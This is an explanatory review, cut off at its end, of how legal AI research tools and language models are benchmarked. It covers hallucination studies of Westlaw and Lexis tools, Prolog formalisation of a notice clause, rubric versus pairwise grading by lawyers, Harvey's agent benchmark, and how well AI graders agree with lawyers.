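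The study tested three products on 202 questions between March and May 2024. Lexis+ AI answered 65% accurately, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research about 42%, and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI only 19%, mostly because 62% of its answers were incomplete. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on about 17% of questions, and Westlaw's tool on 33%. All three hallucinated less than GPT-4 did without a database. Westlaw's tool also wrote the longest answers, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, which gave it more chances to make a mistake.

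People with legal expertise read the answers to produce these figures. The researchers considered AI tools unsuitable for checking themselves on this task. A separate grader agreed with the original labels on 85.4% of a sample of 48 answers, so most of the judgments don't seem to depend on who made them.

The rates are now out of date because, as LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* points out, the study doesn't cover Lexis's Protégé, released in January 2025, or Westlaw's CoCounsel, released that August. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) still complained that Westlaw's and Lexis's AI tools often cited cases that didn't support the stated principle, but one user's experience doesn't show how often this happens overall.

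*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested newer features of Westlaw and Lexis+, including Protégé, on 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance law in the US states. Westlaw AI got 58% right and Lexis+ AI 64%, while answering "yes" every time would have scored 50%. STARA, a research tool that some of the same researchers helped build, scored 83%.

The answer key itself contained errors. Government attorneys had spent more than six months compiling it but had missed, among other things, self-employment assistance laws or programs in five states. Correcting the key raised STARA's score to 92%. The researchers didn't recheck the commercial tools in the same way, so their scores of 58% and 64% may be too low. Westlaw's 300-character limit on questions also forced the researchers to cut most of the background information.

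Other tools have done better on other questions. In October 2025, Vals AI's *VLAIR* compared Alexi, Counsel Stack, Midpage and ChatGPT with a group of lawyers on about 200 US research questions. LawNext reported that the AI products were more accurate than the lawyers (*Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers*, 2025). That comparison didn't include Westlaw or Lexis and used different questions, so the two sets of results don't conflict.

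A measured error rate depends on whether the test counts claims or whole answers, as well as on the system tested. In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) tested eight experimental systems on European data protection law and Luxembourg's civil code. They split each answer into claims and counted those that the evidence contradicted or did not support. The best system, which combined a keyword search with GPT-5, had at least one such claim in 20.1% of its data protection answers and 8.3% of its civil code answers. The worst results, from systems using a small Llama 3 model, were 48.3% and 45.8%. Only 1.5% of the best system's data protection claims were contradicted or unsupported, but the rate per answer was much higher because each answer contained about 18 claims.

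### Whether the answer applies the rule correctly

*CourtReasoner* (Han, Takashima and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI research agents could write the reasoning section of a US court opinion. Each agent received a legal question, the facts and the side it had to support, which could be either the winner or the loser of the real case. In some tests the researchers deleted an important fact so that an agent that found the real opinion online couldn't just copy its argument.

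American lawyers and paralegals scored each answer from 0 to 4 on three points: whether the cited cases were relevant, whether the answer identified the conditions for applying each cited rule, and whether its arguments showed that the facts met those conditions. More than 60% of the frontier models' outputs contained invalid arguments, and more than 53% contained irrelevant citations. These measures are demanding because GPT-4o's answers averaged 2,614 words and a single bad argument could make an answer fail.

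GPT-4o's average score for argument validity fell from 3.08 to 2.25 when it argued for the losing side, and none of its losing-side answers got full marks for validity. Lawyers need to be able to argue for clients who have the weaker case. But part of the drop may be because these positions were harder to defend, since a court had already rejected them. The models also date from early 2025, so the scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

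The reviewers disagreed most about whether arguments were valid. In one test condition, two of them agreed on this only 66.7% of the time. Software can't yet look up whether an argument is valid, as it can look up a citation, but it can apply some rules once somebody has translated them into code.

### Turning a rule into code

Formalisation means rewriting a legal rule in a language that a computer can execute. The notice clause from the tank contract could look like this in Prolog, a programming language for logic:

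```
valid_notice(M) :-
    written(M),
    sent(M, S),
    discovered(defect, D),
    S - D =< 14.
```

The symbol `:-` means "if", and the capital letters stand for values that the program has to fill in. Message M is valid notice if it is written, the buyer sent it on day S, the buyer discovered the defect on day D, and S minus D is at most 14. A lawyer might dispute using the day the buyer sent the notice, because the clause doesn't say whether the buyer has to send it or the seller has to receive it within 14 days.

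The next step is to extract the facts from the story and write them in the same form. According to the buyer, these are `written(text)`, `sent(text, 20)` and `discovered(defect, 10)`. A solver, a program that derives conclusions from the rules and facts, then calculates that 20 − 10 = 10, which is within the limit, and reports that the notice is valid. The notice fails if somebody enters day 1 as the date of discovery, because the difference is then 19, or if nobody enters `written(text)`.

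Some solvers can work without a fixed value for D. The condition 20 − D ≤ 14 holds whenever D is 6 or more, so the buyer only needs to prove discovery on day 6 or later, not on day 10 exactly, provided that a text message counts as "written". Lawyers can then see which disagreements about dates affect the outcome.

But the solver can't determine whether to use day 1 or day 10. If a language model extracts the facts and enters day 10, that entry settles the main legal dispute before the solver starts, and the solver will produce a valid proof from that assumption. Adding the Kansas definition wouldn't help, because somebody would still have to decide whether seeing the rust gave the buyer actual knowledge.

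Tax law is easier to formalise, because much of it already describes a calculation. In 2020, Nils Holzenberger, Andrew Blair-Stanek and Benjamin Van Durme released SARA, a dataset of nine sections of the US tax code and 376 invented cases with known answers. Some cases test whether a provision applies, and others require calculating how much tax a person owes. The researchers translated the statutes and cases into Prolog by hand, and their program solved the task. Language models of the time did poorly when working from the ordinary text.

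Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme tested GPT-3 on SARA in *Can GPT-3 Perform Statutory Reasoning?* (2023). GPT-3 beat the earlier published results, but it did badly on simple questions about invented statutes that it couldn't have seen in training. This suggests its SARA results depended partly on memorized tax law.

More recent systems combine a language model with a solver. In *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025), Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme had language models translate the facts of SARA cases into logic, and a solver calculate the tax. The system improved greatly when it was given the statutes already in logical form, along with translations of similar cases. They estimated that the best version, including tax penalties for its mistakes, would cost users well below what the average American spends on filing. The solver removes errors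 of arithmetic and deduction, but the tax bill will still be wrong if the language model omits or misreads a fact.

Catala, a programming language that Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko presented in 2021, is meant to make translating statutes into code more reliable. Lawyers and programmers work through the text together, writing the code next to the paragraph it implements. They can state a general rule first and add exceptions later, as legislators do, which makes it easier for a lawyer to compare the code with the law. When the team translated the French rules on family benefits, it found a bug in the official software.

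### Asking the same question in other words

Consistency tests don't need an answer key. A tester asks a model whether a buyer gave valid notice, then rewords the question, changes the names or reverses the order of the arguments. These changes don't affect the law, so the conclusion should stay the same. If the model gives a definite answer of valid in one version and invalid in another, the two answers can't both be true. Where the law is unsettled, each conclusion may be defensible, but the model was wrong to present either as certain.

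Models can give contradictory answers even when the wording of a question stays the same. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025), Blair-Stanek and Van Durme asked leading models of the time which side should win in 500 questions drawn from real disputes. The models sometimes favoured different sides when asked exactly the same question again, even on settings meant to minimise randomness. Afane and colleagues found a similar inconsistency in Lexis+ AI, whose answer about a state sometimes changed depending on whether they asked about selected states or all 50. Its overall accuracy was about the same either way, so an accuracy score alone would not have revealed the inconsistency.

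Stability is much weaker evidence that an answer is right. Repeating a question can reveal that a model is unsure, but a model that learned an overruled case from thousands of old documents may repeat it in every version of the question. Trautmann and colleagues tried to detect altered answers by generating several new ones and looking for contradictions. This method was right 66.7% of the time. Having GPT-4o compare the answer with its sources was more accurate, at 76.3%.

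### Scores that check only the result

Software can easily score a test with fixed answers, and many legal benchmarks use that format, including LegalBench for most of its 162 tasks. Magesh and colleagues point out that most of LegalBench's tasks also supply the text the model must analyse, so they don't test whether it can find the right law. For LegalBench's rule-application tasks, someone with legal training read the answers.

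A model can choose the correct answer through bad reasoning. Mishra, Pathiraja and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Shortcomings of LLMs in Step-by-Step Legal Reasoning*, used 175 multiple-choice questions on US civil procedure. In one, Marla moves from Montana to Colorado for a two-year course and may or may not stay afterwards. Her legal home is now Colorado, because she has no definite plan to leave. One model chose Colorado but reasoned that she intended to stay for the length of the course, a fixed period that doesn't meet the legal test.

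GPT-4o chose the right option on 73.7% of the questions, but only 44.5% of its answers combined the right option with error-free reasoning. The second figure is less reliable because it came from an AI grader built on GPT-4o. When checked against human reviewers, the grader accepted between 86% and 94% of sound reasoning steps, depending on which model had written them. If its mistakes were independent, an answer with five sound steps would pass only 48% to 73% of the time. About 60% of GPT-4o's correct choices passed, which is within that range, so wrongly rejected steps could explain the whole gap. The human reviewers did find correct choices that rested on faulty reasoning, but how often this happens is uncertain.

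Judgment-prediction tests, in which a model predicts how a court ruled, have the same weakness. A model that correctly predicts a win for the seller in the tank dispute gets full marks even if it wrongly counted the 14 days from delivery. If sellers won 70 of the 100 disputes in the test, a program that always answered "seller" would score 70%.

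## Should lawyers grade answers by checklist or by comparison?

Automatic scoring can reward a correct result reached through bad reasoning, so developers also ask lawyers to read the answers. A lawyer can check each answer against a rubric, or read two answers and pick the better one. Each method leaves out different parts of what the lawyer noticed.

### Two answers to the tank buyer

Suppose the buyer asks on day 21 whether the text message was valid notice and what to do next. One model writes answer C: "Your notice may have failed. A court could find that you discovered the defect on day 1, when you saw the rust, or on day 10, when the engineer confirmed it. It could also find that a text message isn't 'written'." Another model writes answer D: "Send the seller a letter today. The engineer confirmed the defect on day 10, so you have until day 24, and a letter will remove any doubt about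 the text message."

A lawyer with a rubric might score them like this:

| Criterion | Points available | Answer C | Answer D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees that "discovering" has two readings | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Raises the problem with the text message | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Recommends a letter | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Cites an invented case | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **5** | **3** |

Answer C wins, although many lawyers would rather give the client answer D, because a letter could still save the claim. If the rubric's author had made the letter worth four points, D would have won by 6 to 5. The score depends on the weights as much as on the grader, and the author chose them before anybody had read an answer.

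Suppose six lawyers compare the two answers and four choose D. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a two-thirds chance of winning means that D's reward is 0.69 higher than C's. Nobody had to decide in advance how much a letter should count. But the result doesn't show why the four lawyers chose D, and it hides D's main fault, which is treating day 10 as settled. A comparison also can't show that both answers are bad, since one would still have won if both had cited the same invented case.

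Checklists also take more preparation, because an expert has to write a rubric for each task, and ideally another expert checks it, before grading can start. Comparisons don't need a rubric, but the number of pairs grows quickly, from three pairs for three answers to 45 for ten. Developers can skip some pairs, since the Bradley-Terry model can rank two answers that nobody compared directly if both were compared with some of the same other answers.

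### JudgmentBench

In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the same group of lawyers use both methods. They first published the study in May 2026 and added further tests by November. Their 30 tasks came from a private test set belonging to Harvey, a company that sells AI tools to law firms. Sixteen were transactional, such as revising a clause in a client's favour, and 14 involved litigation, such as drafting questions for potential jurors. Legal experts wrote a rubric for each task, and other experts reviewed it.

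Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all the answers. The researchers created three quality levels by telling the model to be "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" on six qualities: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clarity of reasoning, judgment and nuance. They generated 50 versions of each answer at each level, so two lawyers rarely saw the same text.

The 51 lawyers had a median of 10 years' experience. Eleven worked at two large US firms and took part through their firms' pro bono programs. The data company Snorkel AI recruited and paid the other 40. For each task, a lawyer received one answer from each level and either scored all three against the rubric or compared them in pairs, with no option to call a tie. The lawyers produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons.

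| | Comparisons | Rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the intended order | .908 | .150 |
| Win rate of the higher-level answer | .669 | .542 |
| Median time per judgment | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

The rank correlation is Spearman's, which is 1 when two orders match exactly, −1 when one reverses the other, and 0 on average for random orders. The rubrics therefore did only slightly better than chance. The researchers calculated the correlation after pooling all the lawyers' judgments on a task. The win rate is the share of individual judgments that favoured the answer from the higher level, with tied rubric scores counting as half.

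The rank correlation of .908 looks more impressive than the 66.9% of individual choices that matched the intended order because it pools many comparisons. Each pair of levels received an average of 17 comparisons per task. If 17 lawyers each match the intended order 66.9% of the time and judge independently, their majority will match it about 93% of the time. So a high rank correlation doesn't mean that one lawyer's choice is reliable. Pooling helps less when a rubric's criteria miss the difference between the levels, because adding graders makes the scores more precise without correcting the criteria.

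A lawyer's choice matched the majority of the other lawyers' choices 66.2% of the time. This is hard to interpret as a measure of agreement, because the lawyers judged different versions of the answers. Only three comparisons involved a pair that more than one lawyer saw.

At the median times, ranking three answers takes about six minutes by comparison and 14 by rubric. For ten answers, comparing all 45 pairs would take about 86 minutes, while scoring each answer once by rubric would take about 47. Comparisons were therefore faster partly because there were so few answers, although the rubric times don't include writing the rubrics.

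### Length, artificial levels and weak rubrics

The higher-level answer was longer in 99.3% of the comparisons, and excellent answers were typically about twice as long as intermediate ones. Lawyers could have matched the intended order almost always by picking the longer text, without judging the law. Klein and Hart found in 1968 that law professors' grades also rose with answer length.

To test this, Yang and colleagues asked 12 of the lawyers to judge some of their pairs again. The excellent answer stayed the same, but Claude rewrote the weaker one to reverse the difference in length. If the excellent answer had 1,000 words and the weaker one 500, the new version had about 1,500. Over 300 judgments, the lawyers' preference for the excellent answer fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

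The researchers separated the effect of length, $L$, from everything else, $Q$, with a simple model:

$$p_{\text{before}} = 0.5 + Q + L, \qquad p_{\text{after}} = 0.5 + Q - L$$

Subtracting one equation from the other gives $L = (0.703 - 0.437)/2 = 0.133$, which leaves $Q = 0.070$. The original advantage over chance was 20.3 percentage points, so about 66% of it was associated with length. For answers of equal length, the model predicts that lawyers would choose the excellent one 57% of the time, which isn't far above the rubrics' 54.2%. However, the follow-up used a different mix of pairs, and longer answers may also have scored higher on the rubrics.

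These figures have wide margins of error, and the share of the advantage not associated with length could be anywhere from 6% to 57%. The model also doesn't show that the lawyers were biased, because a longer answer may contain more useful analysis, and rewriting an answer to reach a word count may change more than its length. In the original data, lawyers weren't more likely to choose the longer answer when the difference in length was bigger, possibly because they noticed which answer was longer but didn't care by how much.

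Another weakness is that the quality levels are those the researchers asked Claude to produce, and its answers may not have matched them. A lawyer who correctly saw that a "good" answer was better than an "excellent" one would be counted as wrong. The study had only seven lawyers with at least 20 years' experience, and they chose the higher-level answer 55.7% of the time, compared with about 74% for lawyers with seven years or less. The senior lawyers may have been worse judges or less impressed by extra pages, but the study's results don't show which.

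Claude also raised or lowered all six qualities together, whereas a real memo can be thorough but unclear, or precise about the wrong issue. When the researchers mixed the levels within an answer, comparisons kept a similar advantage, but only an AI grader judged those answers.

Rubrics may have scored low because of how these particular ones were written. One had only two criteria and another had 26. Tests of whether individual criteria separated the levels produced ties about three-quarters of the time. In a sample of five rubrics, 80% of the items related to the six qualities, but mostly to completeness. A rubric that gives credit for mentioning five risks will give the same score to two memos that mention all five, even if only one explains which risk matters.

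The study is good evidence that lawyers can compare a few answers quickly and that some expert-written rubrics miss differences lawyers notice. It is much weaker evidence that comparisons measure legal quality better than rubrics do, because answer length may account for much of the result.

### Do lawyers' preferences share a standard?

A study of contracts teaching gives better evidence on agreement, because several experts judged the same pairs. In *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders and colleagues, 2026), 16 US law professors wrote short answers to typical student questions, then made 2,918 blind comparisons, choosing the answer they would rather give a student. They preferred the AI answers, from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, about 75% of the time.

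When at least two professors judged the same pair of answers, one by Gemini and one by a colleague, they agreed about 77% of the time on policy questions and 65% on hypothetical cases. Salinas and colleagues took this as a sign of a shared professional standard. But two professors who shared only a tendency to pick Gemini's answer 76% of the time would agree on about 63% of pairs. The evidence for a shared standard is therefore strong for policy questions but weak for hypothetical cases, which are closer to what a client asks.

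Longer answers tended to win more often here too, and length was the only measured feature of the writing that was significantly associated with winning more. The AI answers still won more often than length, structure, tone and the other measured features predicted, so their content probably helped.

The professors could also flag an answer as harmful to a student's learning. They flagged 3.5% of AI answers and 12.1% of their colleagues' answers. With little extra work, lawyers could use a flag like this to deal with pairs in which both answers are bad. In the tank example, a lawyer could choose D as the better answer and still flag it for ignoring the risk that the 14 days began on day 1.

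### Reasons that somebody can check

The best argument for rubrics, which Yang and colleagues make despite their findings, is that people can audit the result. A rubric shows which criteria an answer met, while a comparison records only which answer the lawyer preferred. Suppose a law firm wants to know why a tool that advised the tank buyer badly had scored so well. With rubric scores, the firm can check whether the grader gave credit for raising the problem with the text message, reread the answer and dispute that score, whereas a record that D beat C gives it nothing specific to dispute.

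Lawyers can also explain their choices in comments when they compare answers. In its head-to-head tests, Harvey asks lawyers to highlight what they value. But one lawyer may comment on a missing letter and another on the tone, so the comments don't show whether each answer met the same requirement. With a rubric, graders check every answer against the same criteria, at least if they interpret those criteria in the same way.

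An audit can still cover only what the checklist's author thought to include. It can show that D earned one point for recommending a letter, but not why the letter was worth one point instead of four. Developers can combine the two methods by having lawyers read the criteria before choosing between answers, or by asking lawyers which differences explain their choices and writing new criteria from the replies. Yang and colleagues suggest similar combinations but haven't tested them.

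### Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark

Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB) is the largest legal test that uses checklists. It tests AI agents, which work through files and use software over many steps to complete a task. *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) introduced it in May with 1,250 tasks across 24 practice areas and more than 75,000 criteria, or about 60 per task. According to Mercor's *Harvey LAB*, the public set has since grown to 1,749 tasks and more than 100,000 criteria. Lawyers write the criteria, and AI graders apply them.

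In one task, a partner asks for a memo on the $458 million purchase of a fictional software company. The agent must search the company's documents, including eight important contracts, for change-of-control clauses, which give the other party rights if the company is sold. The rubric has 57 criteria covering nine legal issues. One criterion is whether the agent notes that a licence stops being exclusive after the sale. Others cover how serious each risk is, how much money is at stake and what the buyer should do.

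An agent passes a task only if it meets every criterion. This makes the overall score much lower than the score on individual criteria. If an agent has a 94% chance of meeting each of 57 criteria, and the chances are independent, its probability of passing the task is

$$0.94^{57} \approx 0.03$$

or about 3%. It would need to meet nearly 99% of the criteria to pass half of such tasks.

Several organisations have published scores from different versions of the test. In May, *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) reported that every model passed fewer than 10% of Harvey's held-out tasks. In July, Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) gave results from its own version, which had 120 private tasks. The newest scores come from Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), dated 19 November, and Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, whose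 leading models date from the same month. Both use a revised set of 120 private tasks.

| Version | Leading model | Tasks passed | Criteria met | AI graders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvey, May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 7.1% | Not given | Several |
| Artificial Analysis v1.0, July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 14.2% | 93.6% | One |
| Vals AI v1.1, November 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 27.1% | 96.3% | Two |
| Artificial Analysis v1.1, November 2026 | Astra for Law 6.2 | 20.8%, after a penalty for hallucinations | 94.4% | Three |

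The rise from 7.1% to 27.1% may not be due only to better models, because the tasks, software and graders changed too. The leading models also pass more tasks than the simple calculation gives. If each task had 57 independent criteria and Gemini 4 Argon met 96.3% of them, it would pass about 12% of tasks, less than half its actual score. Its failures must be concentrated in some tasks, or some tasks must have much shorter rubrics.

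An answer can meet every criterion in a rubric and still contain a material hallucination, meaning one that would mislead a reader on a point of substance. Under the penalty in Artificial Analysis's newer version, such an answer gets no credit for the task. Artificial Analysis added this check after Harvey's studies with legal professionals found that hallucinations strongly influenced which answers the professionals preferred. Lawyers' preferences had revealed a fault that the checklists didn't adequately cover.

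The check made a large difference for some models. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 met 96.0% of the criteria, more than any other model in the top 15, but averaged 1.68 material hallucinations per task and scored only 8.9%. A rubric's author can list the facts a memo should contain, but not every false statement a model might add.

### Does all-or-nothing scoring suit legal work?

Grupen and colleagues defend the rule by arguing that finding eight of ten risks doesn't make a report 80% useful. Either missing risk could change the price of the deal or emerge after closing, when it is too late to negotiate. A lawyer who receives the report also doesn't know which two risks are missing, and may have to read all the contracts again to find them. An average score of 96% is little help in judging whether the lawyer can skip that work.

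The rule works well for deciding whether an agent's work is ready to send to a client. It works less well for judging a first draft, because a memo that meets 56 of 57 criteria gets the same score as a blank page, even if the missing item is a formatting choice that the reviewing lawyer can fix in a minute. In the tank dispute, answer C would fail because it doesn't recommend a letter. An answer that told the buyer to do nothing and cited an invented case would also fail, even though the client would be far better off with C.

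LAB's criteria also cover questions that competent lawyers may disagree about, such as how serious a risk is. If the rubric requires a rating of "high", a memo that argues well for "medium" may fail the whole task. An ordinary points system would deduct only a point or two.

Mistakes in the rubric or the grading have a similar effect. Vals AI reports that Harvey removed 17 criteria from the private tasks because no agent could have met them. If each belonged to a different task, they had made 17 of the 120 tasks impossible to pass. If an AI grader has a 1% chance of wrongly rejecting each satisfied criterion, independently of the others, a perfect answer to a task with 57 criteria will fail about 44% of the time.

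A developer can keep the strict score and publish others next to it. Vals AI gives the share of criteria met, and Artificial Analysis also shows how often a model misses no more than one or two criteria. For legal work, it might be better to require only the criteria that a client couldn't safely do without, such as real citations and a correct deadline, and to award points for the rest. Lawyers could also disagree about which criteria are essential.

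Harvey made those decisions for LAB. LawNext's *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of LAB* (2026) points out that the benchmark reflects a vendor's view, developed with research partners, of what good legal work looks like. Harvey also has a direct interest in the scores, since its *Post-Training Update* uses held-out LAB tasks to compare a model Harvey trained with competing models. Outside lawyers can at least inspect the public tasks and rubrics and object to Harvey's choices.

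### Ranking answers by several lawyers' preferences

A new benchmark, LegalBench2, will instead rank answers by having several attorneys compare them in pairs. Guha (2026) describes legal quality as a matter of degree, on which experts may reasonably disagree, so the benchmark relies on comparisons. The benchmark's tasks include transactions, litigation, arbitration and civil legal aid, which involves clients and problems that tests built around large law firms tend to miss.

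The LegalBench project's website describes a litigator who needs a summary of a court ruling. One summary states the holding accurately but puts it after two paragraphs of procedural history and omits the limits the court placed on it. The other opens with the holding and explains its limits. A rubric could easily cover the omission, but a comparison also captures how much the order of the material matters to a busy reader. The project asks contributors for pairs of answers written by attorneys, which would avoid JudgmentBench's reliance on quality levels created by a prompt.

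Neither the website nor Guha's September 2026 abstract gives any results, so we don't yet know how often the attorneys agree or whether they favour longer answers. A planned leaderboard for each attorney would show which model writes the answers that attorney prefers. A majority vote would hide disagreement, for example between a lawyer who values a full account of the risks and one who wants the client to send a letter today.

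## Can an AI grader stand in for a lawyer?

AI graders apply the criteria in Harvey's LAB because lawyers can't read every answer from every new model. How well a grader applies them depends largely on what it receives besides the question and the answer. In October 2026, Nagl compared the grader designs that researchers have tried on legal answers and concluded that guidance written for the specific task improves a grader's agreement with lawyers the most.

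### From no guidance to a rubric

A grader without a sample solution or rubric has to supply the law itself. Wendlinger and colleagues had open-weight models grade German criminal-law scripts without either, giving them only a few graded examples. Nagl reports that the models' grades had almost no relation to those research assistants had given the same scripts. One likely reason is that, without a reference answer, a grader judges well only on questions it could have answered itself.

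*PLAWBENCH* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of Chinese legal practice, gives an example of what an AI grader misses without a rubric. In one case, a couple divorced on paper to qualify to buy a home, kept living together and later fell out over lottery winnings. One model's answer scored 76.5 out of 80 without a rubric and 49 with one. The answer reached the right conclusion but didn't explain why the couple divorced, missed an argument about mistake and left out an article of the Civil Code. The rubric helped the grader notice these gaps, but it also changed the standard by reserving 20 of the 80 points for statutes.

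General criteria, such as accuracy and clarity, are the same for every question. They specify which qualities to look for but don't include any of the law. In *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)*, Enguehard, Van Ermengem and colleagues (2025) tested an off-the-shelf grader of this kind on questions about contracts. The grader had the contract and an instruction to judge correctness, but its scores correlated with legal experts' scores at only .08 on one dataset and .02 on another.

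A reference answer gives the grader the law it lacks. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) gave its grader an expert's solution to each German exam case, along with ten general criteria, such as whether the answer finds the issues and applies the rules to the facts. This grader's scores correlated far more strongly with human reviewers' scores, at .76. But the grader and the reviewers differed most on presentation and on results reached by a different route from the reference solution. If the reference answer to the tank buyer's question counts the time from day 10, a grader may mark down a good argument for counting from day 1.

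A rubric written for the task can avoid this by giving points for the argument, whichever day the answer picks. In *GradeLegal* (2026), which Nagl reviews, Al Zubaer and colleagues measured agreement by quadratic weighted kappa, which counts large differences between grades more heavily than small ones. When the grader received both a sample solution and a grading scheme, agreement with the human graders rose from .31 to .60 in criminal law and from .58 to .91 in public law. The public law result comes from only 16 scripts, and the same additions lowered agreement for another model, GPT-5.1. On four US law school finals, GPT-5's grades correlated with the professor's at .78 to .93 when it used the professor's rubric, and at .66 to .80 with a bare prompt.

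Many rubrics now consist of yes-or-no criteria. For *LEXRUBRIC* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), Chinese legal experts wrote 12,337 of them, each worth between −10 and 10 points. The grader decides only whether an answer meets each criterion, and ordinary code adds up the points, which avoids the mistakes language models make in addition. *Legal Research Bench* (2026), a US test, uses the same all-or-nothing rule as LAB and also requires every authority an answer cites to pass a check.

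Experts' time limits how far this can go. Each PLawBench question, with its rubric, took about three hours of expert time. Annotating 872 questions for LexRubric cost about $154,000, or roughly $177 each, and the final benchmark excluded 223 of them.

### Splitting the answer into claims

LeMAJ starts from the answer instead of an ideal solution. Enguehard and colleagues, who work at the legal AI company Robin AI and at Amazon, interviewed four lawyers about how they review someone else's work. The lawyers said they go through an answer one assertion at a time, check each against the contract, and then look for gaps. In LeMAJ, a language model does the same. It splits the answer into small claims, tags each one as correct, incorrect or irrelevant, and adds a "missing" tag for anything important the answer left out.

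One of their examples asks about the payment terms of a service contract. The answer under review states that payment follows a schedule in another document, and that a customer who pays by invoice has 45 days unless the order form provides otherwise. LeMAJ tags the schedule and the 45 days as correct, the remark about the order form as irrelevant, and the supplier's right to suspend its services for late payment as missing. The scores come from counting the tags:

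$$\text{correctness} = \frac{\text{correct}}{\text{correct} + \text{incorrect}} = \frac{2}{2 + 0} = 1$$

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{correct}}{\text{correct} + \text{irrelevant}} = \frac{2}{3}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{correct}}{\text{correct} + \text{missing}} = \frac{2}{3}$$

The relevance score combines precision and recall as $2PR/(P+R)$, which is also 2/3 here. A lawyer could easily dispute the tag on the claim about the exception, because an exception that changes the deadline seems relevant to a question about payment terms. Retagging that claim as correct would raise the relevance score to .86.

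Splitting answers into separate claims helped lawyers agree on correctness but not on relevance. When two lawyers scored 150 answers on a five-point scale, their agreement was .77 for correctness and .53 for relevance. When they tagged each claim separately, agreement rose to .88 for correctness but barely changed for relevance, at .54. A list of claims shows where the lawyers disagree, but it gives them no rule for deciding whether a claim is relevant. A rubric provides that rule because its author has already decided what matters.

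LeMAJ's automatic correctness scores had a correlation of .70 with the experts' scores on questions from LegalBench, but only .26 on Robin AI's own contracts. For relevance, the correlations were .35 and .37. The .70 may be partly due to 20 wrong or partly wrong answers that the researchers wrote and added to the LegalBench set, since planted errors can be easier to find than natural ones. On Robin AI's contracts, LeMAJ's rounded correctness score matched the expert's for 95% of the answers. But typically more than 90% of the answers were fully correct, so a grader that marked every answer correct would have done nearly as well.

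### What "as good as a lawyer" is compared with

*LEXam* (2025), a benchmark of Swiss law exams, provides one of the better comparisons. Three legal experts scored the same 50 answers, as did an AI grader made up of several models, which also had the professor's reference answers. The researchers then left out each expert in turn and checked whether that expert's score or the AI grader's was closer to the average of the other two. The AI grader was closer on 36, 34 and 37 of the 50 answers. The comparison is fair because it measures the AI grader and the left-out expert against the same two experts on the same answers. It shows that the AI grader was closer to the other experts than a typical expert was, but not that the experts were right.

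Most other studies compare the AI grader with one thing and the humans with another.

| Study | What the AI grader was compared with | Grader's agreement | Agreement among the humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nagl and colleagues, BenGER | Average of three blind reviewers, 45 answers | Correlation .76 | .63 between single reviewers |
| *LEXam* | Two experts at a time, 50 answers | Closer than the third expert on 68–74% of answers | Average correlation .70 |
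| Shi and colleagues, PLawBench | Scores of at least three experts | Correlation .72–.86, depending on the task | .84–.88 between each expert and the group average |
| Chen and colleagues, LexRubric | Three experts' rankings of six models, 50 questions | Same order for 90% of pairs | Not reported |
| *Legal Research Bench* | Majority of three attorneys, 341 criteria | Kappa .71–.73 | Kappa .64 between attorneys |

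Nagl warns that the figures for *Legal Research Bench* don't allow a direct comparison between how well AI graders agree with attorneys and how well attorneys agree with each other. The AI graders seem to do better, but they are compared with the majority of three attorneys, which makes fewer mistakes than any one attorney and is therefore easier to agree with.

A simplified calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that answers meet half of the criteria, and that each attorney judges 90% of the criteria correctly, independently of the other attorneys. Two attorneys will then agree 82% of the time, either because both are right (81%) or because both are wrong (1%). That gives a kappa of .64, as in the study. The majority of three such attorneys will be right 97.2% of the time. A fourth, equally accurate attorney would agree with that majority on 87.8% of the criteria, for a kappa of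 .76. The AI graders, at .71 to .73, would then agree with the majority slightly less than a fourth attorney would.

In BenGER the gap narrows without reversing. If $r$ is the typical correlation between two reviewers, the expected correlation between one reviewer and the average of $k$ others is

$$r\sqrt{\frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,r}}$$

With $r = .63$ and $k = 3$, this is about .73. The AI grader's .76 is therefore .03 higher, not .13, and with 45 answers a difference that small could easily be due to chance. *GreekBarBench* (2025), a test built on the Greek bar exam, describes the same mismatch. It compared two lawyers with each other, but compared the AI grader with the lawyers' combined scores.

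PLawBench's comparison instead favors the human experts, because Shi and colleagues compared each expert with a group average that included that expert's own score. Even if three experts gave unrelated scores, each would have a correlation of .58 with their shared average. Correlations of about .86 with such an average correspond to only about .61 between two experts, so the AI grader probably did better against the humans than the table suggests. But the team tried three models as graders on this sample and kept the one that agreed best overall, which tends to overstate how well the chosen model agrees.

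In LexRubric, the AI grader ranked six models, and an average of 13.5 of the 15 pairs (90%) were in the same order as an expert put them. LexRubric doesn't report how often experts agree with each other, so it is unclear whether 90% is close to the best possible. Other AI graders agreed with this grader on about 99% of pairs, but that test covered 18 models with scores from 6% to 75%, so many of the pairs were easy to order. Nagl reports a kappa of .59 for single criteria, which is more useful for judging whether a particular mark is right.

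### Three points too high

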